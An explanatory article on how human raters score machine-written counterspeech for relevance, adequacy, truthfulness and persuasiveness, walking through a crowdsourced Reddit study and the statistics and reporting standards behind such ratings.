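# Human ratings of machine-written replies: what relevance, adequacy, truthfulness and persuasiveness scores measure

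## Background: replies to hostile posts and how they are rated

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful or toxic post and aims for a more civil conversation. Volunteers, campaign groups and ordinary users write it on social media, and researchers have built language models that write it too. To evaluate the machine-written replies, researchers usually show people a post and a reply and ask them to score the reply on a few qualities, such as relevance or persuasiveness. The scores depend on the exact question, who answers it and what that person can know, so a high score for persuasiveness may have little to do with whether the reply changed anyone's mind.

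Counterspeech is appealing because it answers a hostile post without removing it. Deleting posts and suspending accounts bring complaints about free speech, especially when an automatic filter makes a mistake. But writing replies by hand is slow and exposes the writers to a great deal of abuse. These problems have led to interest in language models, which Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, treat as a possible way to answer many posts while still fitting each reply to its post.

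Researchers define counterspeech differently. In *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026) include any direct response meant to undermine hateful speech, and their examples include plain insults. In *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) describe it as non-aggressive speech that rebuts hateful content. A rater deciding whether a vicious joke counts as counterspeech could reasonably say yes under the first definition and no under the second.

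Hate speech attacks people for an aspect of their identity, such as religion, ethnicity or gender. Toxic speech is a wider category that includes any language likely to drive someone out of a discussion, such as a crude insult to a single opponent.

### Whom a reply addresses

Chung and colleagues use an invented post as an example: "Immigrants are invading and stealing our resources." One of their sample replies is the objection that, on the whole, "migrants contribute more to public finances than they take out". Another is a rebuke: "Stop with the racist and derogatory slurs. It's unacceptable to talk this way."

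The obvious person to address is the post's author. A reply might persuade them that the claim is false or the tone unacceptable. The hope is that they then delete the post, stop writing others like it, or return to the conversation more calmly.

In *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) define a bystander as a member of the public who witnesses hate speech first-hand and can decide whether to respond. According to Chung and colleagues, counterspeakers write for bystanders more often than for the author of the hostile post. A reply may keep bystanders who have no firm opinion yet from adopting the hostile one, and it may encourage others to speak up.

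A reply can also be meant to show the people under attack, in this case immigrants who read the thread, that they are not alone and that many readers reject the post. Some replies do only this, such as "Refugees are welcome here", an example from Obermaier and colleagues that contains no argument for the post's author to consider.

A reply can serve one of these aims and fail another. The rebuke might comfort an immigrant but only annoy the author. The point about public finances might sway an undecided reader but leave an immigrant unmoved, since it defends people by citing the taxes they pay. Anyone who rates either reply as "persuasive" has to decide, at least implicitly, whom it is supposed to persuade.

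### Why researchers ask people for ratings

A cheaper method is to compare a system's text with a reference text that a person wrote. The best-known such measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and word sequences that the two texts share. This works tolerably well when the range of good answers is narrow. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) explains that a handful of references cannot cover all the acceptable outputs, so the comparison becomes less meaningful as the task becomes more open-ended.

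Few short texts are as open-ended as counterspeech. If the words about public finances are the reference and the rebuke is the system's output, the two share only the word "to", so the rebuke would score close to zero even though it is ordinary counterspeech. Changing "more" to "less" in the words about public finances would leave nine of the ten words matching but turn the reply into an argument for the hostile post. Adding references helps only a little because, as Chung and colleagues point out, nobody can collect every appropriate reply.

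The other option is to post the replies and observe what happens, which takes a lot of work. Bär and colleagues did this on Twitter/X with 2,664 users. They created their accounts at least three months ahead and made them look natural by posting about sunsets and reposting NASA. They searched for hateful posts by keyword, then checked the matches by hand, partly to meet their ethics board's requirements. After posting the replies, they tracked the users for two weeks, counting deletions and new hateful posts and measuring changes in tone.

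Researchers also disagree about the ethics of live tests. They find recipients through a search, so the recipients have not agreed to take part, as paid raters have. Some researchers object to exposing people to possible harm for an experiment, while others reply that leaving abuse unanswered also harms people. Because the replies are public, misreading an innocent remark as hate speech shames someone who did nothing wrong in front of others. A clumsy or biased public reply may also hurt the targeted group and further provoke the post's author.

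A rating study avoids most of this. The researchers need a set of posts and replies, a questionnaire and willing readers, and they can compare several versions of a system before any reply reaches a real thread. Its drawbacks, according to Chung and colleagues, include money, time, the raters' biases, sensitivity to how questions are asked, inconsistent answers and the strain of reading abuse for pay. Raters are also unusual bystanders, because someone else has shown them the post. In their review of 74 studies, Dinkar and colleagues counted paid annotators as possible bystanders only where a study gave some account of the annotators' own experience or opinions of hate speech online.

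In the terms Gehrmann and colleagues use, ratings are an intrinsic evaluation, which judges a text by itself, and live tests are an extrinsic evaluation, which measures how the text affects people who are doing something with it. The difference hardly matters for relevance, because a reader can see from the post and the reply whether they concern the same thing. But persuasiveness is an effect on people, so raters who judge it from the text alone are predicting that effect.

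### The four criteria

A criterion is a named quality on which raters score a reply. Older studies often included grammar and fluency. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) leaves these out because current language models handle them reliably. Its criteria include the following four.

- Relevance is how far a reply concerns the content of the post it answers: is this reply about this post, or would it fit a thousand others equally well?
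- Adequacy, which many studies call suitability, is how well a reply suits its task: would it do as counterspeech?
- Truthfulness is a label for two different questions, whether the reply is sincere and whether its factual claims are accurate.
- Persuasiveness concerns whether a reply would move someone, and what a rater supplies is perceived persuasiveness, a judgement, as distinct from actual persuasion, a measured change in the attitude or behaviour of the person addressed.

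### Constructs, items and scales

A construct is the property that a researcher wants to measure. The term comes from the social sciences, where researchers can seldom directly observe the properties that interest them, such as a personality trait or a political attitude, and have to infer them from answers to questions. A construct differs from the score that stands for it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates the difference with mathematics tests for language models, where users care whether a model can do mathematics and not much about how it does on any one test.

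Suppose a town wants to know how hygienic its restaurants are and leaves a card headed "Cleanliness" on every table. Guests rate the statement "This restaurant is clean" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Hygiene is the construct, and cleanliness is the criterion. The statement and its five possible answers form a Likert item, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced the method in 1932.

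Strictly, a Likert scale consists of several such statements about one construct, with the answers summed. The card might list the tables, the cutlery, the toilets and the staff's aprons, each rated from 1 to 5, for a total between 4 and 20. With four statements, a mistake on one affects the total less, and the town can check whether the answers rise and fall together, as they should if they reflect one underlying property. Papers on counterspeech, including the one by Cima and colleagues, often use "five-point Likert scale" to mean a single item with five possible answers. This loose usage is harmless as long as readers don't assume that one item is as reliable as a summed set.

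### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across raters, items or occasions. If two raters give the same reply a 2 and a 5, or one rater gives it a 5 on Monday and a 2 on Thursday, the ratings are unreliable. Statisticians often measure consistency across raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Validity is how far a measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture. A card can be reliable without being valid. Imagine a gleaming dining room in front of a filthy kitchen: every guest ticks 4 or 5, night after night, in perfect harmony. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, connect the two ideas to two sorts of error. Random error makes repeated measurements scatter and is a matter of reliability, while systematic error pushes them all the same way and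 is a matter of validity. As a simple model, the answer of guest *i* is

xᵢ = t + b + eᵢ

where t is the rating that the restaurant's hygiene deserves, b is the error that all guests share and eᵢ is the error peculiar to this guest. Across many guests the individual errors tend to cancel, and the average settles near t + b. If the kitchen deserves a 2 and the dining room lifts every answer by 2 points, the average settles near 4. Ten times as many cards would only make the town surer of the wrong number.

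Researchers have several ways of examining validity, each of which catches a different fault.

A measurement has content validity if it covers every relevant aspect of the construct. A persuasiveness question that mentions only the author of the post does not fully meet this standard, because it omits bystanders.

Convergent validity means that the scores agree with other measurements of the same construct. The town could compare its cards with the health inspector's grades. Comparing them with star ratings on a review site would be much less useful, because those reviewers also judged from the dining room. In automatic evaluation of text, the usual proof of quality is agreement with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this agreement proves little if the human ratings are themselves invalid.

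Discriminant validity means that scores do not merely follow some other property. For example, guests who loved the food at a restaurant may tick 5 for cleanliness on a comment card out of general goodwill, so the cleanliness score measures their enjoyment instead. Comparing the scores of a spotless restaurant with dull food and a dirty one with good food would show whether this happens. Similarly, someone rating replies may form one overall impression and base all four scores on it, for relevance, adequacy, truthfulness and persuasiveness.

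Scores have predictive validity if they predict something observable that ought to depend on the construct. For example, if restaurant hygiene ratings have predictive validity, fewer guests should fall ill after eating at highly rated restaurants. For perceived persuasiveness, the corresponding outcome is what people who write hostile posts do after they receive the replies, which a questionnaire for onlookers cannot measure.

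### The chain from construct to score

Chehbouni and colleagues set out a scheme by Robert Adcock and David Collier that has four levels: a broad concept with all the meanings people attach to it, the precise definition a researcher adopts, a scoring procedure, and the scores. For a rating study, it helps to split the scoring procedure in two. Errors can then enter at four steps: when researchers write a definition of the construct, when they turn that definition into a question for raters, when raters answer the question, and when researchers average the answers.

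A definition may leave out part of the construct it is meant to describe. For example, if a town defines kitchen hygiene as the absence of visible dirt, its inspections will not cover whether food is properly refrigerated. Similarly, if a definition of counterspeech omits support for the targeted group, all later judgements of adequacy will omit it too.

A good definition may still lead to a poor question. Suppose a town's experts define restaurant cleanliness in two careful pages on storage temperatures and hand-washing, but guests get a card with only the statement "This restaurant is clean". Guests never see the definition, so they answer according to their own understanding of "clean". Readers of a rating study therefore need the exact statement shown to raters as well as the definition in the paper.

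How a rater answers a question depends on what they know and how much care they take. A restaurant guest who has never seen the kitchen will still rate it if the comment card has no "I can't tell" option. Another guest may be in a hurry, or may like the waiter. Someone rating whether a reply would win over the author of a hateful post is in much the same position as the first guest, because they have read only a few lines by a stranger and don't know how that person takes criticism.

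The five answers have an order, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, and averaging the ratings treats the two steps as equal. Averaging also hides disagreement. A reply that every rater scores 3 and a reply that half the raters score 1 and the other half score 5 both have a mean of 3.0.

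## How a crowdsourced rating study is designed

Researchers first decide which replies to show, whom to ask and how to word the questions. After collecting the ratings, they combine thousands of answers into a result. The experiment by Cima and colleagues is a good detailed example because they published their prompts, their selection rules and the statements that raters saw.

### Choosing the replies

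Cima and colleagues tested whether replies improve when the system writing them has information about the conversation and the person it is answering. They used LLaMA2-13B, a small language model from 2023 that is much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Their prompt told the model to act as the moderator of a Reddit forum and reply briefly and respectfully to a hateful comment.

They varied the model's training and its prompt. They fine-tuned some versions, training them further on 500 pairs of hate speech and counterspeech from the MultiCONAN collection, 2,974 Reddit comments with replies by people who stepped in against hate speech, and about 7,500 ordinary exchanges from political forums. The prompt could include up to two earlier messages from the thread, ten earlier comments by the same author, or a summary of twenty such comments. Combining these options gave 36 configurations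 of the generator.

The comments came from five Reddit forums about US politics. The researchers kept those that scored at least 0.5 out of 1 on Perspective API, Google's automatic toxicity measure. Each comment also needed two earlier messages in its thread and an author with at least 20 comments on Reddit, because some configurations used those messages and the author's comments. This left 128 comments, 85 of them from the large forum r/politics. Obscene language was the most common kind of toxicity, followed by insults. Some comments hardly need counterspeech, such as "Ahh ya sorry! Forgot about that idiot haha."

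Each configuration answered every comment, which produced 4,608 replies, too many for raters to judge. To narrow down the configurations automatically, the researchers scored them on seven measures, such as how many words a reply shares with the post and how easy it is to read, and ranked them on each. They then looked for the single ranking with the smallest total difference from all seven. The difference between two rankings is the number of places each configuration moves, added up over all configurations, so one that is 3rd for readability and 10th in the merged ranking adds 7.

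They used the merged ranking to pick the best and worst configurations in each of three groups: those that fit replies to the community or conversation (adaptation), those that fit replies to the author (personalization), and those that do both. Adding the unmodified model as a baseline made seven configurations.

| Configuration | Fine-tuning data | Context in the prompt | Automatic ranking | Toxic replies among all 128 |
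|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | included for comparison | 0% |
| Thread | none | earlier messages | worst, adaptation only | 0% |
| Thread and history | none | earlier messages, author's comments | worst, both | 0% |
| Fine-tuned 1 | MultiCONAN, political forums | none | best, adaptation only | 13.3% |
| Fine-tuned 2 | replies against hate speech | author's comments | worst, personalization only | 5.5% |
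| Fine-tuned 3 | MultiCONAN, replies against hate speech | author's comments | best, personalization only | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned 4 | MultiCONAN, political forums | earlier messages, author's comments | best, both | 8.6% |

In the last step, the researchers averaged each automatic measure over a configuration's 128 replies to get its typical profile. They then kept the 20 replies closest to that profile from each configuration, 140 in all.

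### The raters and their questions

Cima and colleagues recruited raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 2,444 people saw only the toxic comment and the reply. The other group of 2,353 also saw the name of the forum, the previous message and a summary of the author's comments. Each person rated 14 replies, drawn from all seven configurations and shown in random order. Each reply received roughly 240 ratings per statement in each group.

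These totals leave out people who finished too quickly, got any control question wrong or gave the same answer to everything. The researchers registered their plan before the study and report no departures from it.

Each worker received $0.70, which was above the US minimum wage for the average completion time. At the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, $0.70 pays for just under six minutes, so the average worker spent less than 25 seconds on each reply, including the time to read the post and answer at least six questions. That is enough time to form a first impression, but not to check a fact or think hard about how a stranger would react.

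The instructions defined counterspeech as a response that challenges harmful content and aims for more respectful communication. Workers then rated the following statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Only the group with context saw the last statement.

| Statement | Criterion |
|---|---|
| "The response is relevant to the toxic post." | Relevance |
| "The response is suitable as counterspeech." | Adequacy |
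| "The response is truthful (i.e., honest, sincere)." | Truthfulness |
| The reply would persuade the post's author "to re-engage in the conversation in a civil manner". | Persuasiveness (author) |
| The reply would steer the whole conversation "back to civil discourse". | Persuasiveness (conversation) |
| "The response was generated by AI." | Artificiality |
| The reply is "personalized (as opposed to being generic)" to the context of the post. | Contextualization |

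The paper has a definition of each criterion, but apart from the definition of counterspeech, workers had only these statements to go on.

### From ratings to a result

Cima and colleagues first ran a Friedman test, which ranks the seven configurations separately for each worker and checks whether some rank higher overall than chance would explain. This test doesn't show which configurations differ, so they then compared each one with the baseline using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. That test subtracts each worker's baseline score from their score for the configuration, ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones.

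Suppose three workers' differences are +3, +2 and −1. Their ranks by size are 3, 2 and 1, so the positive ranks add up to 5 and the negative ranks to 1. The effect size, called the rank-biserial correlation, is

r = (R₊ − R₋) / (R₊ + R₋) = (5 − 1) / (5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

The statistic r is 1 if every difference favours the configuration, −1 if every difference favours the baseline, and 0 if the two sides balance. It does not measure how many points separate the ratings, so it is 1 whether every worker prefers the configuration by one point or by four.

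When a study makes many comparisons, some will probably look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with six comparisons a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.008. The researchers aimed for about 2,500 people per group to detect differences of 0.2 standard deviations. A paired comparison among that many people can detect differences of less than 0.1 standard deviations, so a statistically significant advantage may still be very small.

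In the group without context, the configuration with thread and history beat the baseline on adequacy and on persuading the author. Its gains on relevance, truthfulness and steering the conversation were not significant. The configuration with only the thread did about as well as the baseline. In the group with context, the thread-only configuration significantly beat the baseline on persuading the author, and the one with thread and history scored much higher on contextualization. Most of their other gains were not significant.

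All four fine-tuned configurations did worse than the baseline in both groups on relevance, adequacy, truthfulness and both kinds of persuasiveness. Workers without context found the fine-tuned replies more human but worse, perhaps because these replies no longer sounded like a moderator stepping in.

The evidence for the losses is stronger than the evidence for the gains. The losses appeared in both groups and for every fine-tuned configuration, whereas the configuration that stood out for persuading the author differed between groups. In *Contextualized Counterspeech*, the first report of this experiment, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2025) called the result the first success at generating effective contextualized counterspeech. They also reported that, among the heaviest users of social media, the configuration combining thread and history beat the baseline on both persuasiveness statements.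 The 2026 version more cautiously treats the scores only as evidence of perceived persuasiveness.

### What the selection left out

Both configurations that did well had come last in their groups in the automatic ranking. If the researchers had sent raters only the top-ranked configurations, they would have missed both. The 29 configurations that nobody rated may include other good ones.

The choice of replies had a more serious effect, because none of the 140 rated replies was toxic by the 0.5 threshold. Their highest toxicity score was 0.41. Yet between 3.1% and 13.3% of replies from the four fine-tuned configurations were toxic. A random draw of 20 replies from each would on average have included about six toxic replies among the 80.

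The selection method explains the gap. Toxicity was one of the measures in the profile, so a toxic reply from a mostly harmless system lies far from that system's average and is dropped by a rule that keeps the closest replies. This rule is reasonable for studying what a configuration usually writes, but someone deciding whether to let a system post in public also needs to know about its worst replies, since a single abusive answer from a moderator's account could do more harm than many bland ones. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned configurations would probably have looked even worse without this filter.

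The same procedure may also have affected the comparison with the baseline. The researchers chose the 20 replies separately for each configuration, so the replies may answer different posts. If one configuration's typical replies answered milder comments, workers might have found those replies more persuasive for that reason alone. Choosing 20 posts at random and showing every configuration's reply to each would avoid both problems.

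### The wording of statements and scales

Workers in this experiment agreed or disagreed with statements. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) distinguishes this format from a direct rating, where the rater answers a question such as "How fluent is this text?" on a scale from "not at all fluent" to "very fluent".

The difference matters because some people tend to agree with statements whatever their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Here agreement counts in a reply's favour on every statement except the one about AI, so acquiescence would raise nearly all the scores. It would have little effect on comparisons between configurations, because each worker rates all seven with the same tendency, but it would make a mean above 3 weaker evidence that raters found the replies persuasive.

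Older workers gave slightly lower scores for persuading the author (a correlation of −0.19 with age), for steering the conversation (−0.20) and for whether AI wrote the reply (−0.17). Cima and colleagues suggest that older people may be warier of AI-written text, but warier people might be expected to agree more often that a reply came from AI. A general difference in how readily people agree with statements, known as acquiescence, would account for all three correlations, though other explanations are possible. Researchers can test for it by adding statements with the opposite meaning, such as "This reply would make the author angrier", and checking whether the same people agree with both.

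The instructions label only the two ends of the scale. A worker who gives a reply a 3 for persuading the author may mean that it has an even chance of doing so, that it would help a little, or that nobody could know. Labeling every point or adding a "can't tell" option would separate some of these meanings, but labels are also open to interpretation. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, point out that the step from "slightly negative" to "moderately negative" may not equal the step from "moderately negative" to "strongly negative".

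The most common rating scale has five points. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 papers on text-generating systems and found five-point scales in 54 of them. A simpler option is a yes/no question. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, note that such questions are easy and cheap to ask, and good enough if the systems differ a lot. A small difference may not show up in the answers, in which case the researchers have paid for data they cannot use.

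This experiment measures most criteria with one statement each. Persuasiveness has two, but they concern different people, so the researchers analysed them separately. Likert scales are meant to combine ratings of several statements into a total, but only one of the 37 papers that used them in the review by Amidei and colleagues did so.

The order of questions can also influence the answers. Cima and colleagues randomised the order of the configurations, which spreads tiredness and practice evenly over them but does not stop one statement from affecting the next. Someone who has just agreed that a reply is relevant and suitable may go on agreeing that it is sincere. After the first reply, every worker also knows that a question about AI is coming and may read the other 13 replies with that in mind. Putting the AI question to a separate group would avoid this.

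### Comparing replies instead of scoring them

Raters can also compare replies directly. Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, used this method for 390 replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. A language model wrote one reply for every combination of three claims, 13 rhetorical techniques and ten writing styles. Five political science students read a claim with two replies and had to choose which was more convincing, which stirred stronger emotions and which people were more likely to share.

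A forced choice between two replies removes the effect of differences in how people use a scale. A lenient rater who mostly gives 4s and a strict one who mostly gives 2s may prefer the same reply. A choice can also separate two replies that would both get a 4. Kronfeld and colleagues later improved their prompts and asked two of the students to compare replies from the old and new versions. The students found the new version more convincing in about 82% of cases. When both replies came from the same version, the choices were consistent with chance, as expected if neither reply was better. But these two students had been the most consistent of the five, so a wider group would probably have agreed less.

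Pairwise comparison does not show how good the winning reply is, because one reply wins even when both are hopeless. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of replies. The 130 replies to a single claim form 8,385 pairs. Kronfeld and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choices to estimate which techniques and styles tend to win. This approach does not require a judgement on every pair.

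Ranking more than two texts at a time gives more information per task. In best-worst scaling, a rater sees four texts and picks the best and the worst, which settles five of the six possible pairs. But best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as choosing a category for each text, according to an estimate that Han and colleagues cite.

A continuous scale, such as a slider from 0 to 100, still has raters judge one item at a time but lets them give finer answers. Han and colleagues tested several formats on 100 product reviews, collecting ten ratings per review in each format. Raters judged how positive the reviewer felt, and the researchers compared these ratings with the reviewer's star rating. Ratings from a seven-point scale and from a slider both had a correlation of 0.881 with the stars. When raters clicked on a blank line instead, the correlation was 0.877, but they agreed with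 each other less. Splitting the seven-point question into one part for positive feelings and one for negative feelings lowered its correlation to 0.828.

A finer scale did not help here, but there is better evidence for letting raters compare texts. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes an experiment by Belz and Kow in which preference judgements detected differences between systems better than a rating scale and varied less from person to person. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dusek and Rieser combined continuous scores with comparison and obtained more reliable ratings than with traditional methods. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk* (2021), workers who scored stories one at a time failed to distinguish machine-written from human-written ones, although English teachers could. The workers' judgements improved when they saw the two kinds side by side.

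These experiments used texts such as weather reports, product reviews and stories, which contain most of the information a rater needs. Seeing a second reply does not help a rater predict how an angry stranger will react to counterspeech. Still, it seems sensible to show raters two replies to the same post together and ask them to score each one. Researchers would then learn which reply raters prefer and whether they think either is good.

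### Why answers on a scale are not distances

The order of the five answers is clear, but the distances between them are unknown. Suppose 100 workers rate the persuasiveness of a reply from each of two systems:

| Number of workers who answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 3.0 |
| System B | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 3.0 |

The means are equal, but half the workers agree that B's reply is persuasive and only a fifth agree that A's is. Thirty workers strongly disagree that B's reply is persuasive, while none do for A's.

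Suppose people reserve "strongly agree" for exceptional replies, so that the step from 4 to 5 is twice as large as the others. Counting each 5 as a 6 raises B's mean to 3.2 and leaves A's at 3.0. If the step from 1 to 2 is twice as large instead, each 1 should count as 0, and B's mean falls to 2.7. Whether B scores above, below or equal to A therefore depends on the distances between points on the scale, which nobody has measured.

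Of the 85 papers with rating or Likert scales in the review by Amidei and colleagues, 68 assumed equal distances between scale points and only three justified the assumption. Amidei and colleagues cite research that found the usual methods fairly robust for such data. They also consider the assumption easier to defend when ratings of several statements are summed, because one person presumably uses the five points in the same way throughout. But Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, warn that an analysis that assumes equal distances offers no sure way to detect the errors it causes.

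The tests in the Reddit experiment use ranks, which avoids some of this difficulty. Some remains because the Wilcoxon test starts by subtracting one answer from another, so a rise from 1 to 3 counts for more than a rise from 4 to 5. Rank tests also use only part of the information in the data, according to *Ordinal Models*, a teaching text.

A cumulative link mixed model treats the answers as ordered categories. It assumes that each worker has an impression of a reply that can take any value on a continuous line, and that four thresholds divide this line into the five answers. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps can have different sizes. In the version that Howcroft and Rieser use, the probability of answer k is

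P(Y = k) = Φ(τₖ − η) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − η)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, τₖ is the threshold between answers k and k + 1, and η is the centre of the impressions. For the lowest and highest answers, the outer thresholds are minus and plus infinity. With thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and η = 0, about 31% of answers are 4 or 5. If a better configuration raises η to 0.5, the share becomes 50%. This basic version only moves the centre, so a system that divides opinion, like B, would need a further term for spread.

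The word "mixed" refers to the way the model builds up η:

η = effect of the configuration + effect of the rater + effect of the reply

The rater's effect accounts for people who are generally lenient or strict, and the reply's effect accounts for replies that are unusually good or bad. The reply's effect matters especially in the Reddit experiment, which had thousands of raters but only 20 replies per configuration. More raters would give a more exact average for those 20 replies but no information about the other 108. If three of the 20 were unusually good, the Wilcoxon test would treat their high scores as evidence about the whole configuration, whereas a mixed model would give a more uncertain estimate. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not model raters and replies together, and they recommend mixed models for future work. A mixed model would still not correct for the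 removal of toxic replies during selection.

Howcroft and Rieser measured the benefit of ordinal models by simulation. They estimated realistic amounts of variation from existing rating studies, generated artificial ratings with a known difference between two systems, and counted how often each model detected it. The ordinal model always did better than a comparable model that assumed equal distances between rating points, and with 50 texts it was about as sensitive as the other model was with 100. The test favoured the ordinal model somewhat, because the artificial ratings came from a model of the same kind. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on ordinal models for the statistical software R.

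### What a study should report

Readers can judge a study's design only if the study's report describes it. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) found little agreement on how to evaluate such text, and especially wide variation in how researchers use human raters. In 2021, Shimorina and Belz introduced the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a standard form for describing these studies, which Belz and Thomson revised in *HEDS 3.0* (2025). Its five sections cover the publication and its resources, the systems, the sample and raters, the criteria, and ethics.

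Researchers complete the criteria section once for each criterion. They copy the definition and the exact question that raters saw, and give the number of possible answers. They also report how they combined the answers, which tests and effect sizes they calculated, and how closely raters agreed. Version 3.0 has separate questions about agreement between raters and about one rater's consistency with their own earlier answers.

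Belz and Thomson recommend filling in the form and registering it publicly once the design is final and before the study starts. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), which lists 20 questions from the form's first version, points out that most of the answers are available by then. Filling it in early can also expose weaknesses while there is still time to correct them.

Most of the form could be filled in for the Reddit experiment, but two entries fit it poorly. In the first version, the options for selecting outputs include random and balanced samples. The experiment used the replies nearest to an average, so its method would go under "other" with an explanation. The form also has an entry for the statistical power of the sample of outputs, but Cima and colleagues calculated how many people they needed, not how many replies.

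A study with a complete datasheet can still use a poor question, but the datasheet makes it easier to notice when two studies use the same name, such as "adequacy", for different qualities. For this reason, researchers using version 3.0 match their own name for each criterion to a standard list of definitions.

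## Relevance and adequacy

Researchers need a standard list of criteria because they often use one name for several qualities, or several names for one quality. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers on text-generating systems, published at two specialist conferences between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations and used 204 different names for what raters judged. Howcroft and colleagues regrouped the evaluations by what the raters had apparently judged, and found 71 qualities. Papers used "fluency" for 15 qualities or combinations of qualities, including correct grammar, ease of reading and sounding human.

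The regrouping took some guesswork, because 279 of the evaluations lacked a definition and 311 lacked the question that raters saw. When nine specialists separately tested their method on ten other papers, their agreement on which quality each evaluation measured was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12). They improved their instructions before the final round, but the total of 71 still depends on many judgments that could have gone either way.

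More recent surveys cover far more papers in less detail. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the criteria from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025. Among the criteria that human raters judged, appropriateness and engagingness were most strongly associated with research on dialogue systems, which, like counterspeech, answer someone. But the models sorted the criteria by name, without their definitions, so the survey is better evidence of which words researchers use than of what raters judged.

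### Frames of reference

Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, expanded the 71 qualities into a standard list of 111 criteria by adding 455 uses of criteria from 120 recent papers. For each evaluation, they asked what would make one system better than another, and ignored details such as the number of raters. For example, one experiment timed eight people who booked flights by talking to a computer, and another timed 200 people who searched the web. In both, the better system is the one that lets people finish sooner, so both measure task completion speed.

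The main division in QCET is by frame of reference, meaning what a rater has to compare the text with. There are four possibilities:

- **The output alone.** A rater can judge a reply's grammar without seeing anything else.
- **The input.** A rater compares the reply with the post it answers.
- **A target output.** Someone compares the reply with a model answer, as BLEU does automatically.
- **Something external.** A rater needs to know about the situation, the audience, the facts or the effect on a user.

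QCET has an entry called "Relevance to Input", under which a better system produces texts that are more relevant to their input "in a given sense", and the researcher has to specify that sense. A reply to the invented post about immigrants stealing resources could be relevant because it mentions immigrants, disputes the claim about resources, or objects to the tone.

Adequacy is harder to place. Its closest match is "Appropriateness", which has an external frame of reference because it concerns whether a text is right for a particular situation or audience. Belz and colleagues separate this from naturalness, which concerns how likely people are to meet a text in that situation, not whether anyone should use it there. On a rowdy political forum, for example, an obscene insult is natural but inappropriate.

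But a rater could also take "suitable as counterspeech" to mean only that the reply counts as counterspeech. QCET also has an entry for this, "Correctness of Outputs", which covers checks such as whether a question generator has produced a question. The two readings can lead to different scores. A weak but genuine objection to a hateful post might get a 5 from a rater checking whether it is counterspeech and a 2 from one judging whether it is good enough to post.

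When a criterion's name, its definition and the question put to raters disagree, Belz and colleagues go by the question, since that is what raters answer. Raters in the *RankME* study, for instance, judged whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence, so Belz and colleagues classify its "naturalness" criterion as native-speaker likeness. By the same rule, adequacy in the Reddit experiment means whatever workers understood by "The response is suitable as counterspeech."

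A criterion can have a standard name and still leave unclear what raters should look for. Under QCET's definition of appropriateness, a better system produces texts that are "more appropriate" in a given context. Raters therefore need to know the context, but the definition doesn't specify which features make a reply appropriate.

Researchers in machine translation use "adequacy" in an older, narrower sense, to mean how much of the original meaning a translation preserves. Howcroft and colleagues classify the question "is all the meaning of the input preserved?" as one of correctness relative to the input. In this sense, an adequate translation of a hateful post is as hateful as the original. A reply that preserved the post's meaning would be useless as counterspeech, so adequacy scores in the two fields measure different things.

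### Definitions in counterspeech studies

Definitions vary even within counterspeech research. In *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024) asked raters about suitability and relevance, using definitions that differ from those of Cima and colleagues.

| Study | Criterion | What it covers | Does the reply have to oppose the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
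| Hong and colleagues | Relevance | Whether the reply is appropriate to the content of the hateful comment | Not stated |
| Cima and colleagues, definition in the paper | Relevance | Whether the reply fits the content and context of the thread | No |
| Cima and colleagues, statement shown to workers | Relevance | Whether the reply is relevant to the toxic post | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Suitability | Whether the style suits the conversation and the reply follows the local rules of civility | Not stated |
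| Cima and colleagues, definition in the paper | Adequacy | Whether the reply is a suitable intervention that addresses or challenges the harmful content | It must address or challenge it |
| Cima and colleagues, statement shown to workers | Adequacy | Whether the reply is suitable as counterspeech | Only if the rater takes "counterspeech" to require it |

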